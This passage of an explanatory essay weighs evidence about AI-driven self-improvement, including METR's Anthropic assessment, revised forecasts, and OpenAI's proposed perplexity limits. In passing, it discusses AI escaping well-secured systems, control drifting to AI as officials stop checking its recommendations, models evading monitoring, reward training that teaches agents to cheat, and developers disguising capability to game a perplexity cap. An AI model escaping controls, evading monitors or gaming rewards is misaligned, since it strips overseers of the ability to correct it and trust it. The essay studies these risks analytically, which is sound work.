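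For the second test, an employer would give agents tasks drawn at random from everything its staff planned to do that month, before anyone decided which ones suited an agent. This would remove the main uncertainty in OpenAI's figures, which cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate. Agents would waste some time on tasks they couldn't do, so companies have little reason to run the test unless someone asks them to.

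It is harder to credit an idea to a person or an agent than to credit a completed task, because a researcher may improve an agent's suggestion or the agent may have found it in an old paper. One solution is to give people and agents the same chips and deadline, then have reviewers test the best proposals without knowing where they came from. Developers could also retrain a small model several times, leaving out one change each time, to see how much each idea contributed.

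To measure growth at fixed computing power, a company would have to record the computation it uses for experiments as well as for training. Otherwise it could buy more chips, run more experiments and mistake the resulting progress for self-improvement.

Misconduct by AI is the least useful of these tests for telling the two views apart, because both groups of authors agreed in 2025 that AI would remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. They disagree about whether outside controls can contain misaligned AI. Repeated escapes from well-secured systems would therefore be better evidence than more examples of cheating.

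Control over decisions is hard to measure directly. If officials overrule an AI on 2% of building permits, the AI may be right 98% of the time, or the officials may have stopped reading its recommendations. An auditor could test this by planting 100 plainly wrong recommendations and counting how many the officials catch. If that number fell steadily from 90 to 20 over repeated audits, it would show that control was passing to the system even though officials still signed every permit. This could also happen without an intelligence explosion, so it would support the prediction that AI will become dominant without confirming that it will do so by that fast route.

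### How forecasters revised their dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and admitted that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. That makes it hard to settle the dispute with METR's best-known graph, which plots time horizons.

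The largest revision came five days after METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect that scenario's "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace the best human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

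They reached the first date by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Project's own model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growing research benefit from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
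| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be, because the methods share much of their evidence and nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. In the first row, keeping only the matching runs also means trusting the most extreme futures in a model that has just failed. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model failed but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required runs to show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later.

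If the overall factor were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, and most of the surprise would disappear.

The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton. Someone who has already accounted for METR's assessment shouldn't count other people's reactions to it as new evidence, unless those people know something more.

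### Objections to the revisions

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Tadepalli (2026) largely endorses METR's findings but concludes that people were reacting too strongly. His main objection is that METR studied the automation of AI research, while most people who expect a long wait for superintelligence doubt that this automation would soon lead to it. They think even a superhuman AI researcher would need data from other fields that is slow to collect. A doubling of Anthropic's pace was about as likely on their view as on the other, so it can't show which view is right. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains part of the speed-up.

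Tom Davidson of Forethought, by contrast, treats the same report as strong evidence that full automation is closer and moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). For him, the crucial question is whether AI would keep improving itself at an accelerating rate if computing power were held fixed. He divides this feedback loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

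Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. On the second, he says that a doubling of pace rules out the most severe bottlenecks some economists expected, but not ones that take effect later. That conclusion depends on where the extra effort came from. If Tadepalli is right about experiments, Anthropic may have avoided the bottleneck partly by adding computing power, which a loop on fixed hardware couldn't do. On the third, Davidson points out that anyone who doubts AI caused the speed-up needs another explanation for why progress became easier.

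Evidence from a second company suggests a smaller effect. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. If AI were already driving a powerful loop, it would probably show up at both companies, since their public models are about equally capable. But OpenAI could be a few months behind in using its agents. Another year of data from both companies would be far more informative than either result alone.

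Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also complains that forecasters who needed METR to tell them about rapid progress should have revised their views months earlier.

### Where to start

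Two people can read the same evidence correctly and still disagree because they start from different prior probabilities. The table shows how much each person's estimate would change.

| Starting probability | After an observation with ratio 1.2 | After one with ratio 6 | After two independent ones with ratio 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 6% | 24% | 65% |
| 20% | 23% | 60% | 90% |
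| 50% | 55% | 86% | 97% |

Williams's demand for extraordinary evidence amounts to giving the claim a low prior probability. Someone who starts at 1% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds. A few observations that are much more likely if the claim is true could provide that, but a thousand anecdotes couldn't if both views predicted them equally well.

The right prior depends on how one describes the claim. No earlier technology has compressed a century of progress into a decade, but many trends that had lasted seven years have continued for two more. Default scepticism should therefore apply most strongly to the last premises, about sudden transformation and control, and much less to the premise that agents will keep improving. This is compatible with Williams's scepticism, which is more about the speed and scale of change than its direction.

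He also argues that society should give heavy weight to the chance that sceptics are wrong when making decisions. Even if the chance of losing control of society were 5%, a sensible government would take precautions, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

### Who gains from the claim

The academic James O'Sullivan argues in his essay "The Politics of Superintelligence" that talk of superintelligence serves AI companies by making their products sound momentous, presenting their leaders as the people best placed to manage the danger, and drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. Anthropic was preparing to go public during METR's assessment, according to ETV Bharat, so investors had money at stake in how powerful its models sounded.

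AI companies do have a motive to exaggerate, but that doesn't prove the claim is false. A company might exaggerate a technology that really is about to change the world. Williams also observes that many people who believe the claim don't work for AI companies, and that the industry has built something that demonstrably works, unlike Theranos, Elizabeth Holmes's blood-testing company, which collapsed in scandal.

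The strength of a statement as evidence depends partly on the speaker's motives. Altman would probably have announced the singularity whether or not it was near, so his announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An admission that hurts the company is more informative. OpenAI gained little by revealing that its agents failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to please sceptics when its public report in August understated the acceleration. Critics have motives too, since someone who has spent years predicting a collapse would be embarrassed to be wrong.

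### Companies' control of the data

The companies also own the best evidence. After Anthropic's redactions, METR could publish its broadest conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but not most of the evidence behind those conclusions. Mother Jones quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra calling for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

Secrecy makes a reported doubling of pace weaker evidence. Suppose a real doubling has a 60% chance on one view and a 10% chance on the other, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the assessment would have reported a doubling whatever the truth, because of misleading data or a mistake that nobody outside can find. The chance of seeing the report is then 72% on one view (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6) and 37% on the other (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1). The ratio drops below 2, and a person who gave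 the first view a 20% chance should raise that to 33% instead of 60%. The 30% is only an illustration, but readers who could examine the evidence might bring it close to zero.

No METR employee owned Anthropic shares at the time, but METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Six METR staff are to receive "employee-like" access to Anthropic's offices and researchers, which should produce better evidence. But Mother Jones notes that companies grant this access at their own discretion, and that it leaves evaluators far less independent than bank examiners are expected to be. A company that dislikes an assessment can decline to host the next one.

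### The argument over perplexity

In late November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common yardstick that companies already use. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for tracking perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of

−ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

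so a lower number means better predictions. OpenAI calculates it mainly on its own internal code. On that material GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on limits that none will cross until they can monitor AI better, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date.

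The great advantage of next-token prediction over benchmarks as a measure is that models can still improve at it. However, small language models were already better than people at guessing the next token several years ago, so no score marks the point at which a model becomes superhuman at anything else.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own figures. Perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, called pretraining, and misses the trial-and-reward training that follows. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

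| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan warns that such a limit would push companies towards more reward-based training, where badly designed scoring can teach agents to cheat. He would rather combine capability tests, checks on whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based at the companies. He also suggests that companies wait before using a new model to develop the next one.

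In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-model frontier. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into other ways of improving their models, which would weaken the cap further.

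Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be useful alongside other measures.

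Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different material. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figure barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though its models improved enormously. He also reports Toby Ord's concern that the recent steep fall may partly be a measurement artefact, but doubts this himself.

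Pachocki's prediction about pretraining is the most useful part of his essay for telling the two views apart. He thinks that as soon as 2027 AI could set off an avalanche of discoveries in pretraining, like the one in mathematics. He attributes the rapid improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. If log-perplexity fell faster in 2027 for the same amount of training computation, and AI had supplied most of the new methods, sceptics would struggle to explain it. If the improvement still depended on adding more chips, the avalanche would not have happened. OpenAI already has the records needed to check this, but it would have to publish the computation used for each score as well as the score.
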